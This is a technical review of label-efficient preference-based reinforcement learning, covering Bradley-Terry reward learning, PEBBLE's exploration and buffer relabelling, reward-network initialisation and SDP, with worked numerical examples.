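# Label-efficient preference-based reinforcement learning: query selection, reward-network initialisation, PEBBLE, SURF and few-shot preference learning

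## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from judgements about which of two short clips of behaviour is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores every step the agent takes, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect a high total. In preference-based methods, a neural network learns the reward function from a teacher's choices between pairs of clips, and the agent learns to score well under it.

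Learning a reward from comparisons is useful because people can recognise many goals they could not write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A formula over the robot's sensor readings can look about right and still reward behaviour nobody wanted. Demonstrations are the usual alternative, but few people can demonstrate how a one-legged robot should do a backflip. Comparing two clips only requires the ability to judge them, and Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Each comparison takes a person several seconds and yields about one bit of information, so the number of comparisons an agent needs matters in practice.

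### The training loop

The *agent* is a program that controls, say, a simulated robot. At each time step it receives a *state* (joint angles and velocities, or the screen image in a video game) and picks an *action* (motor torques, or a joystick move). The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick actions. A *reward* is a number assigned to one state and action, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted slightly.

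A *segment* is a run of consecutive states and actions, typically a second or two of video. A *query* is a pair of segments shown to a *teacher*, a person or program that judges which is better. The teacher's answer is the *label*. The teacher can prefer either segment, call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the query is discarded. The *reward network* takes a state and an action and outputs a predicted reward.

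Training goes round in a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. In a feedback session, the program cuts segments out of the stored experience, pairs them up and shows the pairs to the teacher.
3. The reward network trains on all the labels so far.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total predicted reward, and the agent goes back to acting.

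Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. Later work mostly alternates between them. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) held a feedback session every 20,000 steps on one walking task and every 30,000 on another.

Labels have to be collected throughout training as the policy changes, which is one reason it is hard to use fewer of them. Christiano and colleagues tried the simpler approach of collecting all the labels before training the agent, and the results were poor. Early clips show only early behaviour, so the reward network learns part of the goal, and an agent that maximises part of a goal can behave strangely. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies.

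### From labels to rewards

The reward network outputs rewards, but the teacher only supplies choices, so the method needs a formula that turns one into the other. Nearly all the work in this area uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Write $R(A)$ for the sum of predicted rewards over all the steps of segment $A$, and $R(B)$ likewise. The *preference predictor* is

$$P[A \succ B] = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

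where $A \succ B$ means that the teacher prefers $A$. Only the difference between the two sums matters. Chess ratings work the same way: a gap in Elo points translates into a probability of winning.

To train the network, write the label as two numbers $(y_A, y_B)$: $(1,0)$ if the teacher prefers $A$, $(0,1)$ for $B$, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one query is

$$L = -\,y_A \ln P[A \succ B] \;-\; y_B \ln P[B \succ A]$$

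and training changes the network's weights so as to lower this loss over all the labels.

Suppose the predicted rewards in $A$ sum to 2.0 and those in $B$ to 1.0. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the teacher does prefer $A$, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If the teacher prefers $B$, it is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference $R(A)-R(B)$ is $P[A \succ B] - y_A$, which is −0.269 if the teacher prefers $A$ and +0.731 if the teacher prefers $B$. The slope is therefore about 2.7 times as steep for the label the network considered less likely. A label that the network already predicts with near certainty barely changes the network, even though it takes the teacher just as long to provide.

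A label also constrains only the sum of predicted rewards over each segment. If each segment has 50 steps, one label constrains 100 predicted rewards together, without identifying which steps made the difference. The network has to learn that from many overlapping comparisons.

Real teachers make mistakes, and under the plain formula the loss on a wrong label grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. In the example, the predicted probability becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$, and the loss on any single label cannot exceed $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0.

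### What the labels leave open

Add a constant $c$ to every predicted reward. In a segment of $H$ steps the sum rises by $cH$, so the predictor becomes

$$\frac{e^{R(A)+cH}}{e^{R(A)+cH} + e^{R(B)+cH}} = \frac{e^{cH}\,e^{R(A)}}{e^{cH}\left(e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}\right)} = P[A \succ B]$$

and nothing has changed. With 50-step segments and $c = 0.1$, the sums of 2.0 and 1.0 turn into 7.0 and 6.0, and the probability is still 0.731. The cancellation needs segments of equal length, and Lee and colleagues compare only such segments in B-Pref. It follows that no number of labels can fix the overall level of the rewards. Whatever level the network has before the first label, the preference loss does nothing to correct it.

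The effect of an added constant depends on the task. If every episode runs for the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy stays the best. If an episode can end early, say when the robot falls over, the constant can change which policy is best. A large positive constant favours policies that merely keep the episode going, and a large negative one favours falling over at once. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their tasks for a related but different reason, which was that ending an episode at a fall reveals part of the task without any label.

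Scaling the rewards does change the predicted probability. Doubling every reward in the example gives sums of 4.0 and 2.0 and a probability of 0.881. If the labels all agree with the network's ordering, scaling the rewards up always lowers the loss, so they can keep growing for as long as training continues. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to zero mean and a constant spread. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which the next section covers, passes the network's output through a tanh function to keep each reward between −1 and 1.

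Most of these systems train an *ensemble* of reward networks, usually three, that learn from the same labels but start from different weights. Christiano and colleagues also gave each network its own random resample of the labels, then normalised and averaged the outputs. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's errors. The ensemble also provides a rough measure of uncertainty. If three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for one query and 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58 for another, the averages are identical, but the predictions *disagree* much more on the first. Many methods for choosing queries are based on that spread.

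### Learning the policy from a reward that keeps changing

Once the reward network exists, any reinforcement learning algorithm can in principle train the policy, but the choice affects how much experience the agent needs. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from the current policy's behaviour, so it needs new samples for each update. An *off-policy* algorithm stores past experience in a *replay buffer* and reuses it. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) identifies on-policy learning as a major reason deep reinforcement learning needs so many samples, since even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps.

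Their own algorithm, soft actor-critic or SAC, is off-policy, and most of the work on label efficiency in simulated robotics uses it. It trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic*, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. SAC draws stored transitions from the buffer and moves the critic towards the target

$$r_t + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \ln \pi(a|s)\,\right]$$

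where $\gamma$ is the discount, a number slightly below 1, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the policy picks $a$. It then moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. The term with $\alpha$, the temperature, is a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping the choice of action random. The bonus encourages the agent to explore instead of settling early on one way of doing things.

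The problem is $r_t$, which in preference-based learning is the reward network's output at the time the agent took the step. If the network gave 0.2 then and would give 0.7 now, the critic still trains on 0.2, even though newer labels have changed the estimate. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by using on-policy algorithms, which discard old experience. PEBBLE instead uses *relabelling*, recomputing every stored reward each time the reward network changes.

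Lee and colleagues argue in the PEBBLE paper that an agent that needs a lot of experience also needs a lot of feedback. The link isn't strict, because the experimenter sets the number of labels and a slow learner doesn't automatically use more. But a slow learner does have to spread the same labels over a longer run, and it relies for longer on rewards that nobody has checked against its latest behaviour.

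### Test suites and scripted teachers

Hiring people for every experiment is too expensive, so researchers mostly use tasks that already have a reward function and hide it from the agent. The comparisons come from a *scripted teacher*, a program that can access this reward. Given two segments, it adds up the true reward in each and labels the one with the larger sum as preferred. It answers instantly, and the experimenter can score the trained agent on the same hidden reward.

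The standard locomotion tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) built on the MuJoCo physics simulator. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and evaluation episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1,000 on every task. The reward for the Cheetah, a planar two-legged runner, is a tenth of its forward speed in metres per second, capped at 1. The Walker earns reward for an upright torso, for height and, in the walking and running tasks, for forward speed.

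If the Cheetah runs at a steady 4 m/s in one 50-step clip and 3 m/s in another, the true rewards are 20 and 15, and the scripted teacher prefers the faster clip. It would prefer 4.00 m/s to 3.99 m/s just as consistently, although no person could see the difference. Results with scripted teachers are therefore best read as showing what can be achieved with perfect answers.

Robot manipulation experiments use Meta-World, a set of 50 tabletop tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a door, pressing a button or picking up an object and placing it. *Unlocking Generalization for Robotics via Modularity and Scale* (2025) describes each task as having a hand-designed reward at every step and a separate success signal. The scripted teacher bases its answers on the reward, but papers usually report success, so the reported results don't quite measure what the teacher judged. The second version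 of the tasks introduced new reward functions, which change the scripted teacher's answers, so label counts from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

Both suites are still in regular use: *V-Simba* (2026) reports results on 18 Control Suite tasks, and *METTA* (2026) on Meta-World.

### Where the method came from

The idea of comparing short clips goes back to 2012, when Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed a simulated expert pairs of short trajectories that began in the same state. Earlier work had asked for judgements about much longer stretches of behaviour. Their method inferred the expert's target policy directly, without a reward network. It assumed that the expert preferred whichever trajectory looked more like that policy's, with some Gaussian noise in the answer. They tested it on a swinging two-link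 robot, a car in a valley, a pole on a cart and a bicycle, all small tasks. On the car task, it took more than 500 random queries to match 50 carefully chosen ones. On the two-link robot, 25 random queries were enough and careful choice added little. Later work has continued to find that choosing queries carefully helps much more on some tasks than on others.

Christiano and colleagues applied the approach to deep neural networks and tested it on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors saw clips of one to two seconds and took three to five seconds to answer the average query. They gave 700 labels for each robotics task, which takes between 35 minutes and an hour at that pace. Each Atari game required 5,500 labels.

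With 700 labels, the robotics agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as scripted labels and equally efficient, except on the four-legged robot task, where they worked better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an upright posture. However, each result with human labels comes from a single run, and on two of the eight tasks the labeller was one of the researchers. Atari was harder, and agents trained on human labels often did only about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels. On Q\*bert, they never got past the first level. The most persuasive result came from a task with no reward function, in which a one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries that took less than an hour of human time.

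In the same paper, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That calculation holds for minimum-wage labour, but if the labels came from a specialist paid ten times as much, they would cost $360, while the computing would still cost $25.

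In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) addressed two weaknesses of learning from preferences. Preferences carry little information, only "a few hundred bits per hour" by their estimate, and an agent that explores at random produces clips with little variety, which makes the teacher's answers even less informative. They therefore started with demonstrations, training the agent to imitate recordings of an expert player before the teacher began comparing clips of its play. The agent learned off-policy from a replay buffer that stored no rewards. The reward network computed them whenever the algorithm needed them, so they were never out of date.

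They tested nine Atari games with up to 6,800 labels, most of them from a scripted teacher. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 labels beat one with all 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, both hard to explore, preferences alone produced no progress. On most of the other games demonstrations made no significant difference, and on Enduro, where the expert was not very good, they made performance worse. The saving therefore depends on the game, and it requires someone who can already do the task, a requirement that comparisons were supposed to remove.

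### Where labels can be saved

The training loop wastes labels at several points, starting before the agent has learned anything. Christiano and colleagues used a quarter of their robotics labels to compare clips from an untrained policy, in which the robots flailed. An agent that has already learned to move in varied ways, with or without demonstrations, gives the teacher more varied behaviour to compare.

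The reward network also usually starts from random weights, so it has to use its first labels to learn what a better initialisation, or training on earlier tasks, might have provided without them.

The next step is to choose which pairs to show the teacher. An answer the network could already predict changes it little, as the slopes in the worked example show, but the pair it is most uncertain about may be one that a person can't tell apart either. If the teacher replies "can't tell", the query takes the usual few seconds and produces no label.

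Preference labels can also be generated automatically. Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the agent's early play with a clip from a demonstration and labelled the demonstration as better. This added $2k$ labels to the $k$ they requested from annotators at the start. The extra labels helped on games that were hard to explore, but they made the agent worse on Breakout, where the demonstrations were poor and labelling them as better was unreliable.

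## Producing behaviour worth comparing: PEBBLE

The policy's weights are random at the start of training, so the robot moves randomly. Suppose the Cheetah, the two-legged runner, twitches its way forward at 0.02 m/s in one 50-step clip and at 0.05 m/s in another. Its hidden reward is a tenth of its speed, so the clips score 0.10 and 0.25 in total, and a scripted teacher prefers the second. This label is correct but contains almost no information about running. The true reward keeps rising up to 10 m/s, and the reward network must extrapolate to nearly all of that range from clips that cover less than 1% of it. A person would probably decline to choose, since both clips just show a robot twitching.

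Lee and colleagues point out in B-Pref that an agent that starts this way needs many steps and many queries before it makes any progress.

PEBBLE, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2021, tackles this by letting the agent explore before anyone asks the teacher anything. Unlike the demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues used, this takes only some extra simulation. PEBBLE combines the exploration with off-policy learning, and the whole algorithm has five steps:

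1. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike the ones it has already visited. There is no task yet and no teacher.
2. In a feedback session, the program draws pairs of segments from the replay buffer and the teacher labels them.
3. The reward networks train on all the labels collected so far.
4. The program uses the new networks to recompute the reward of every transition in the buffer.
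5. SAC trains the actor and critic on the buffer while the agent gathers new experience. When the next session is due, the program goes back to step 2.

Steps 2, 3 and 5 are the ordinary training loop. Steps 1 and 4 are what PEBBLE adds to it.

### A reward for reaching new states

The exploration reward comes from entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If $p(s)$ is the probability density of the states the agent visits, the entropy of those states is

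$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(s)\right]$$

An agent that keeps returning to the same few postures has low state entropy, and an agent that spreads its time over many postures has high state entropy. (SAC's own entropy bonus is something else, since a robot can choose its actions very randomly while lying in one place.)

Nobody knows $p$, so the program has to estimate it from the $N$ states in the buffer. Take one stored state $s_i$, which is a list of $q$ numbers, and let $d_i$ be the distance from it to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A ball of radius $d_i$ around $s_i$ contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, which is a share of $k/N$. The volume of the ball is $c_q d_i^{\,q}$, where $c_q$ depends only on the number of dimensions. Dividing the share by the volume gives the density:

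$$p(s_i) \approx \frac{k}{N c_q d_i^{\,q}}$$

In other words, where the neighbours are far away, the density is low. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over all the stored states gives

$$\mathcal{H}(s) \approx \frac{q}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln d_i \;+\; \ln\frac{N c_q}{k}$$

The full estimator has one more correction term, which depends only on $k$. Neither that term nor the second term above depends on where the states lie. For a given number of states, then, the only way to raise the estimate is to raise the sum of the $\ln d_i$. PEBBLE turns each state's contribution to that sum into a reward for the agent:

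$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \ln \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state to the current one.

In a simple example with $k = 3$, a walking robot's state consists of only its torso height in metres and its forward speed in metres per second. In most of the states in the buffer, the robot is lying on the floor. If it is lying at (0.30, 0.00) and its third-nearest neighbour is (0.33, 0.04), the distance is 0.05 and the reward is $\ln 0.05 = -3.00$. If it gets up and lurches forward, reaching (1.20, 1.20), its third-nearest neighbour might be (0.30, 0.00). The distance is then 1.5 and the reward is $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$.

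The second state initially earns 3.41 more reward than the first. Once the agent has been there often enough to leave three stored states within 0.05, the reward there also falls to −3.00, and the agent has to look elsewhere. The logarithm also stops a few extreme states from dominating, because doubling the distance adds 0.69 to the reward whether the distance goes from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 1.5 to 3.0.

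This exploration has limits. The reward weights all the numbers in the state equally, so a joint velocity that swings by several radians per second counts for more than a torso that rises by a metre. Clips that are far apart by this measure may not look very different to a person. The exploration is also short. At 1,000 steps per episode, it covers only ten episodes, which is very little time to learn anything as coordinated as walking. The teacher gets a wider range of falls, lunges and half-recovered postures, some clearly better than others.

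On a physical robot, the phase may also produce undesirable behaviour, since there is no feedback yet to discourage it. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains reward networks on feedback from a vision-language model, warns of this but keeps a similar warm-up, which is acceptable because all its experiments run in simulation.

### Feedback sessions

For the Walker and the Cheetah, the largest budget in the PEBBLE paper was 1,400 labels, collected in ten sessions of 140 with 20,000 steps between sessions. If the first session comes straight after exploration, at step 10,000, the tenth falls at step 190,000. The labels have then run out, and the agent goes on training with a reward network that no longer changes. The Quadruped had 70 labels per session, so the same budget was spread over twenty sessions.

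Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per query. At that rate, a person would need 7 to 12 minutes for one session of 140 queries and 70 to 117 minutes for the full budget. Only the first session, which supplies a tenth of the labels, draws entirely on behaviour from before the agent had learned anything about the task. For Christiano and colleagues, that share was a quarter.

Keeping the sessions equal in size doesn't seem to hurt PEBBLE much. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared this schedule with two others that used the same total number of labels. One started with sessions twice as large and shrank them, and the other started with sessions half as large and grew them. Neither gave a big gain on most tasks. That is a little surprising, because early labels set the agent's general direction, while late ones correct the reward network on behaviour it hasn't seen before.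 Neither kind of label seems to matter enough more than the other for a fixed schedule that favours it to help much.

Within a session, the program draws more candidate pairs than it needs and shows the teacher the ones on which the reward networks disagree most. Later sections examine this method of selection.

PEBBLE averages the outputs of three reward networks. B-Pref lists each network as having three layers of 256 units and a final tanh. The tanh bounds the reward at each step but does little to limit the confidence of the predicted preference, because rewards are summed over a segment. If one 50-step segment earns 0.1 more per step than the other, the sums differ by 5 and the predicted probability that it is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-5}) = 0.993$.

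### Relabelling the buffer

Every feedback session changes the reward network, so the rewards already in the buffer go out of date.

Suppose that in the first session the teacher mostly compares a standing Walker with one on the floor, and prefers the standing one. The reward network learns to give standing a high reward. When the agent later stands still for a step, the network gives that step 0.8, and the transition goes into the buffer with that reward. In the second session the teacher sees some clips of stepping and prefers those. The updated network gives 0.1 for standing still and 0.5 for stepping forward.

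Let the discount be 0.99, and let the next state be worth 10 in either case. Without relabelling, the critic's targets are

$$\text{stand still: } 0.8 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.7 \qquad \text{step forward: } 0.5 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.4$$

so the critic rates standing still higher, and the actor moves towards it. The teacher has already corrected this mistake, and the reward network has learned the correction, but the agent goes on standing there because the old number is still in the buffer. With relabelling, the program passes the stored state and action through the new network and overwrites 0.8 with 0.1. The target for standing still drops to 10.0, and stepping forward wins.

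The gap of 0.3 grows when the agent can repeat the same behaviour. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 0.8 at every step adds up to $0.8/(1-0.99) = 80$, while 0.5 adds up to 50 and 0.1 to 10. The critic would learn that standing still forever is worth 80, when it is worth only 10 under the current reward network.

Relabelling works because only the reward in a stored transition goes out of date. The state, action and next state record the simulator's physics, so they remain valid whatever the teacher prefers.

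Relabelling also takes little compute. At step 190,000, relabelling the whole buffer with three networks takes 570,000 evaluations. SAC in B-Pref draws 1,024 transitions for each update on the Control Suite, so at one update per step it processes about 20 million transitions between two sessions 20,000 steps apart. At that rate, SAC would reuse each stale reward about a hundred times before the next session, which is why stale rewards do so much damage.

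Relabelling also lets the agent reuse data from the exploration phase. Those first 10,000 transitions enter the buffer with novelty rewards unrelated to the task. After the first session they carry predicted task rewards, and SAC can learn from them. Relabelling doesn't directly update the critic, whose weights still reflect the earlier rewards until it is trained further on the new targets.

### Results with a scripted teacher

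Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three Control Suite tasks (Cheetah running, Walker walking and Quadruped walking) with budgets of 400, 700 and 1,400 labels. A scripted teacher answered the queries, and each curve averages ten runs. The main baseline was *preference PPO*, their reimplementation of Christiano and colleagues' method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy algorithm. They gave it more labels than PEBBLE, either 1,400 or 2,100. They also trained SAC and PPO on the true reward, to show how well each algorithm does without having to learn the reward.

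With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC with the true reward on all three tasks. Preference PPO failed to match PPO with the true reward, even with its larger label budget. PEBBLE therefore lost less performance than Preference PPO by learning its reward from labels. Comparing each method with its own reference matters because SAC is stronger than PPO on these tasks and would probably have beaten it with any reward.

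On six Meta-World tasks, including pressing a button, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC with the true reward and did better than preference PPO on every task. These results needed far more labels than those on the Control Suite, from 2,500 to 50,000, for segments of only 10 steps. At three to five seconds each, 2,500 labels would take a person between two and three and a half hours, and 50,000 would take 42 to 69 hours. The Control Suite results suggest that one patient person could train a robot in an afternoon, but the larger Meta-World budgets would take much longer. The Meta-World results also depend on a scripted teacher, which can provide this many labels without pay or fatigue.

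These comparisons don't make clear how much of the advantage comes from exploration and how much from off-policy learning. In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues also added the exploration phase to preference PPO, which improved it on the Quadruped and the Walker. So the phase is useful outside PEBBLE, and part of the original gap arose because the baseline lacked it.

The other test is in B-Pref, where Lee and colleagues gave both methods an exploration phase (10,000 steps for PEBBLE and 32,000 for preference PPO) and chose queries for both by disagreement. They tuned each method's settings separately for each task. PEBBLE still did better in most cases, with the largest gains in robot manipulation. Since both methods explored first and chose queries the same way, PEBBLE's remaining advantage must come mostly from learning off-policy with a relabelled buffer. The comparison covers two locomotion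 and two manipulation tasks, again with ten runs each.

### The contribution of each component

Lee and colleagues also tested PEBBLE's components by adding them one at a time to plain SAC with a learned reward, on Quadruped walking with 1,400 labels. Relabelling greatly improved performance. Also adding exploration made the agent learn faster and reach a higher final performance.

The PEBBLE paper attributes the second gain to better labels, arguing that a teacher who sees diverse behaviour gives answers that produce a better-shaped reward. This is plausible, and it is the reason for exploring before querying, but exploration also gives SAC a more varied buffer and a policy that can already move the agent. These might speed up learning even if the labels were no better. An experiment could separate the two effects by letting the agent explore as usual but taking the first queries from a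 random policy's behaviour, or by doing the reverse. The ablation includes neither version, so it supports exploration as a component of PEBBLE but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better labels.

It also covers only one task, Quadruped, where a difference is easier to show. Walking requires coordinating four legs, so a random policy is especially unlikely to produce anything that resembles it.

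In a separate test on the same task, Lee and colleagues varied the segment length and found that segments of 50 steps worked better than single steps. One likely reason is that 1,400 comparisons of 50-step segments cover up to 140,000 state–action pairs, whereas 1,400 comparisons of single steps cover at most 2,800. Longer segments also give the teacher more context, although each label then has to be divided among more predicted rewards. But the advantage here can't be that longer segments are easier to judge, because the scripted teacher adds up the rewards perfectly at any length.

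### Trials with human teachers

To show that PEBBLE can learn behaviour for which nobody has written a reward function, Lee and colleagues acted as the teachers themselves:

| Robot | Behaviour | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | Swinging the pole round like a windmill | 50 |
| Hopper | Backflip | 50 |
| Quadruped | Waving a front leg | 200 |
| Walker | Walking on both legs | 200 |

They also trained the pole to spin clockwise or anticlockwise, and the Quadruped to wave its left or right leg, by giving different answers.

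Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to teach a one-legged robot a similar trick, eighteen times as many as the 50 used for PEBBLE's backflip. The ratio is a poor estimate of what PEBBLE saves, because the two experiments used different implementations of nearly everything and neither tried to find the smallest number of labels that would work. The evidence in both cases is mainly video of a robot doing what its teachers wanted. PEBBLE's teachers had also designed the algorithm, so they knew what sort of answers would help it. Someone new to the system might need more labels, or might give up on some of the early clips.

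The Walker trial is the most relevant to interpreting the rest of the evidence. An agent trained on the Control Suite's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on only one leg. The reward doesn't depend on how many legs the robot uses, so this wasn't a bug in the training. With 200 labels from a human teacher, the Walker learned to use both legs and moved more naturally.

A scripted teacher could not have made that correction, because it computes its preferences from the same reward and would rate the one-legged gait as highly as any other gait with the same score. So when PEBBLE matches SAC on Walker walking, it has recovered what the formula rewards, which is less than what a person would mean by walking. The human trial shows that a person's preferences can add what the formula leaves out, at least when the person would notice the fault immediately.

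### PEBBLE as a base for later work

These results date from 2021, and researchers still build on the algorithm. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) begins its history of online preference-based learning with PEBBLE and lists several methods that modify one part of it. One of them, RUNE (2022), extends exploration into task learning. PEBBLE stops rewarding novelty after the first 10,000 steps, whereas RUNE adds a bonus during task learning for states on which the reward networks disagree. This leads the agent to seek out behaviour whose reward is still uncertain given the labels so far.

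Some recent systems keep most of PEBBLE but replace the source of the labels. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses PEBBLE and its SAC updates for online learning, and transfers preferences from earlier tasks so that the new task needs no human labels. Others reuse only PEBBLE's policy learning. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) takes its SAC implementation from PEBBLE but learns from ratings instead of comparisons. It also uses PEBBLE as one of its baselines.

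Later methods have kept relabelling more often than exploration. *CoRe* (2026) relabels the whole buffer after every reward update, as PEBBLE does, but drops the exploration phase. It can do without one because it searches for a reward formula before training begins, so the agent has a reward to optimise from the first step. Exploration is most useful when the system starts with no information about the task, so methods that get such information from elsewhere need exploration less. Other methods still explore, but in new forms. *PB$^2$* (2025) trains a whole population of policies on the state-entropy reward before asking for any preferences, and later draws its queries from all of them.

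PEBBLE's varied clips make it easier for a teacher to give useful answers, but it has no way to detect wrong ones. Its main weakness in this later work is that it treats every label as equally reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulated four teachers, one of whom systematically preferred the worse clip. On Meta-World's Sweep Into task, plain PEBBLE's success rate stayed near zero, while the paper's version, which learns how far to trust each teacher but otherwise trains the policy in the same way, reached about 85%. When the fourth teacher answered at random instead, plain PEBBLE learned the task to some extent.

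## Setting the reward network's starting weights

PEBBLE's exploration phase gives the teacher better clips to compare, but its three reward networks still start from random weights. This would matter little with thousands of labels, because training would overwrite most of the random initialisation, but much of it remains after training on only 50.

Suppose an agent moves around a 7×7 grid and the reward network is a table with one number per cell. The teacher labels ten pairs of five-step clips. Early clips mostly stay near the starting corner, so they might cover 15 of the 49 cells. The other 34 keep their starting values, and if one of those is high, the agent heads for it regardless of what the teacher wanted. A neural network generalises, so a label also changes its output in states outside the clips, but those changes may be wrong.

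*Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) calls this problem degeneracy, meaning that very different reward functions can explain the same answers and produce very different policies. Its extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. This example comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the program infers a reward from demonstrations, and it fits preferences less well. A zero reward predicts 0.5 for every pair and has a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ on each label, so a few consistent answers are enough to push the network away from it. Functions that agree on the labelled clips but differ elsewhere are harder to rule out.

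The initial reward function also affects which questions the teacher gets, because the agent goes where the predicted reward is high and later queries come from the clips it records there. If the function overestimates a state's reward, the agent visits that state and the teacher's labels can correct the error, though this uses up some of the labels. An underestimated state may never be labelled, because the agent avoids it.

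### Random weights

The usual methods, such as Xavier and Kaiming initialisation, draw each weight at random from a range that depends on the layer's width, so that signals neither grow nor shrink too much as they pass through the network. This spreads the weights evenly, but the initial rewards can still be uneven. Verma and Kambhampati plotted them over a grid and found them "patchy", with peaks that moved when the random seed changed. The agent did much better when the seed put high rewards near the goal than when it put them elsewhere.

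Some researchers consider this randomness useful because it leads the agent to try different behaviours. Verma and Kambhampati accept that it can produce varied clips but point out that many early queries still show two nearly identical ones. Accidental exploration also matters less in PEBBLE, because its first phase is designed to explore.

### A constant reward for every visited state

Verma and Kambhampati's remedy is to flatten the network's output before the first query. The agent explores as in PEBBLE, and the program then trains the reward network to give every visited state the same value $\varepsilon$, by minimising

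$$L_P = \sum_{s \in D} \lVert \hat r(s) - \varepsilon \rVert_2$$

where $D$ is the set of visited states. This happens once, needs no labels and takes little computation. In their example $\varepsilon = 0.4$, and afterwards almost every cell of the grid has a predicted reward of 0.4.

They tested this on two grids where the agent starts in the top left corner and the goal is in the bottom right. The scripted teacher's hidden reward is minus the distance to the goal. On the 7×7 grid they compared five initialisations, with three runs each. Theirs performed best and varied less between runs than any other except all-zero weights, which performed consistently badly. On the 15×15 grid it beat Kaiming initialisation, the only alternative they tried there.

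This establishes very little, because the main claim is that results vary less from run to run, and three runs are too few to estimate variation well. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The grids are also so small that 15 episodes of exploration can reach a large share of the cells. A robot's state consists of many continuous numbers, so exploration covers only a tiny fraction of the possible states. Verma and Kambhampati left robot tasks to future work.

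They recommend a non-zero constant, but their experiments don't show that its value matters. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged, so 0.4 should work no better than 0 when episodes have a fixed length. All-zero weights did poorly because they prevent the network from learning, however many comparisons it gets. Write the network's output as $\hat r = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the last hidden layer. If every weight and bias is zero, $h$ is zero for every input. The gradient for $w$ is proportional to $h$, and the gradients for earlier layers are proportional to $w$, so all of them vanish. Changing $b$ only adds the same amount to both segments, which doesn't change the preference loss. A network *trained* to output a constant has non-zero weights that cancel out on the visited states, and labels can still change them.

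### Low rewards for poor behaviour: SDP

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also train the network towards a constant, but only on behaviour they expect to be bad. Their method, sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP), has four steps:

1. A random policy generates 50,000 transitions, and the program labels each one with the lowest reward the task allows, usually zero.
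2. The reward network trains on these pseudo-labels by ordinary regression.
3. The same transitions go into the agent's replay buffer. The agent then acts and learns for a while, which changes its behaviour.
4. The usual loop begins, with queries drawn from the new behaviour and not from the original 50,000 transitions.

The pseudo-labels are slightly wrong, but on the Control Suite a random policy's true rewards are close to zero. The extra simulation is small compared with training, since most runs lasted between half a million and a million steps.

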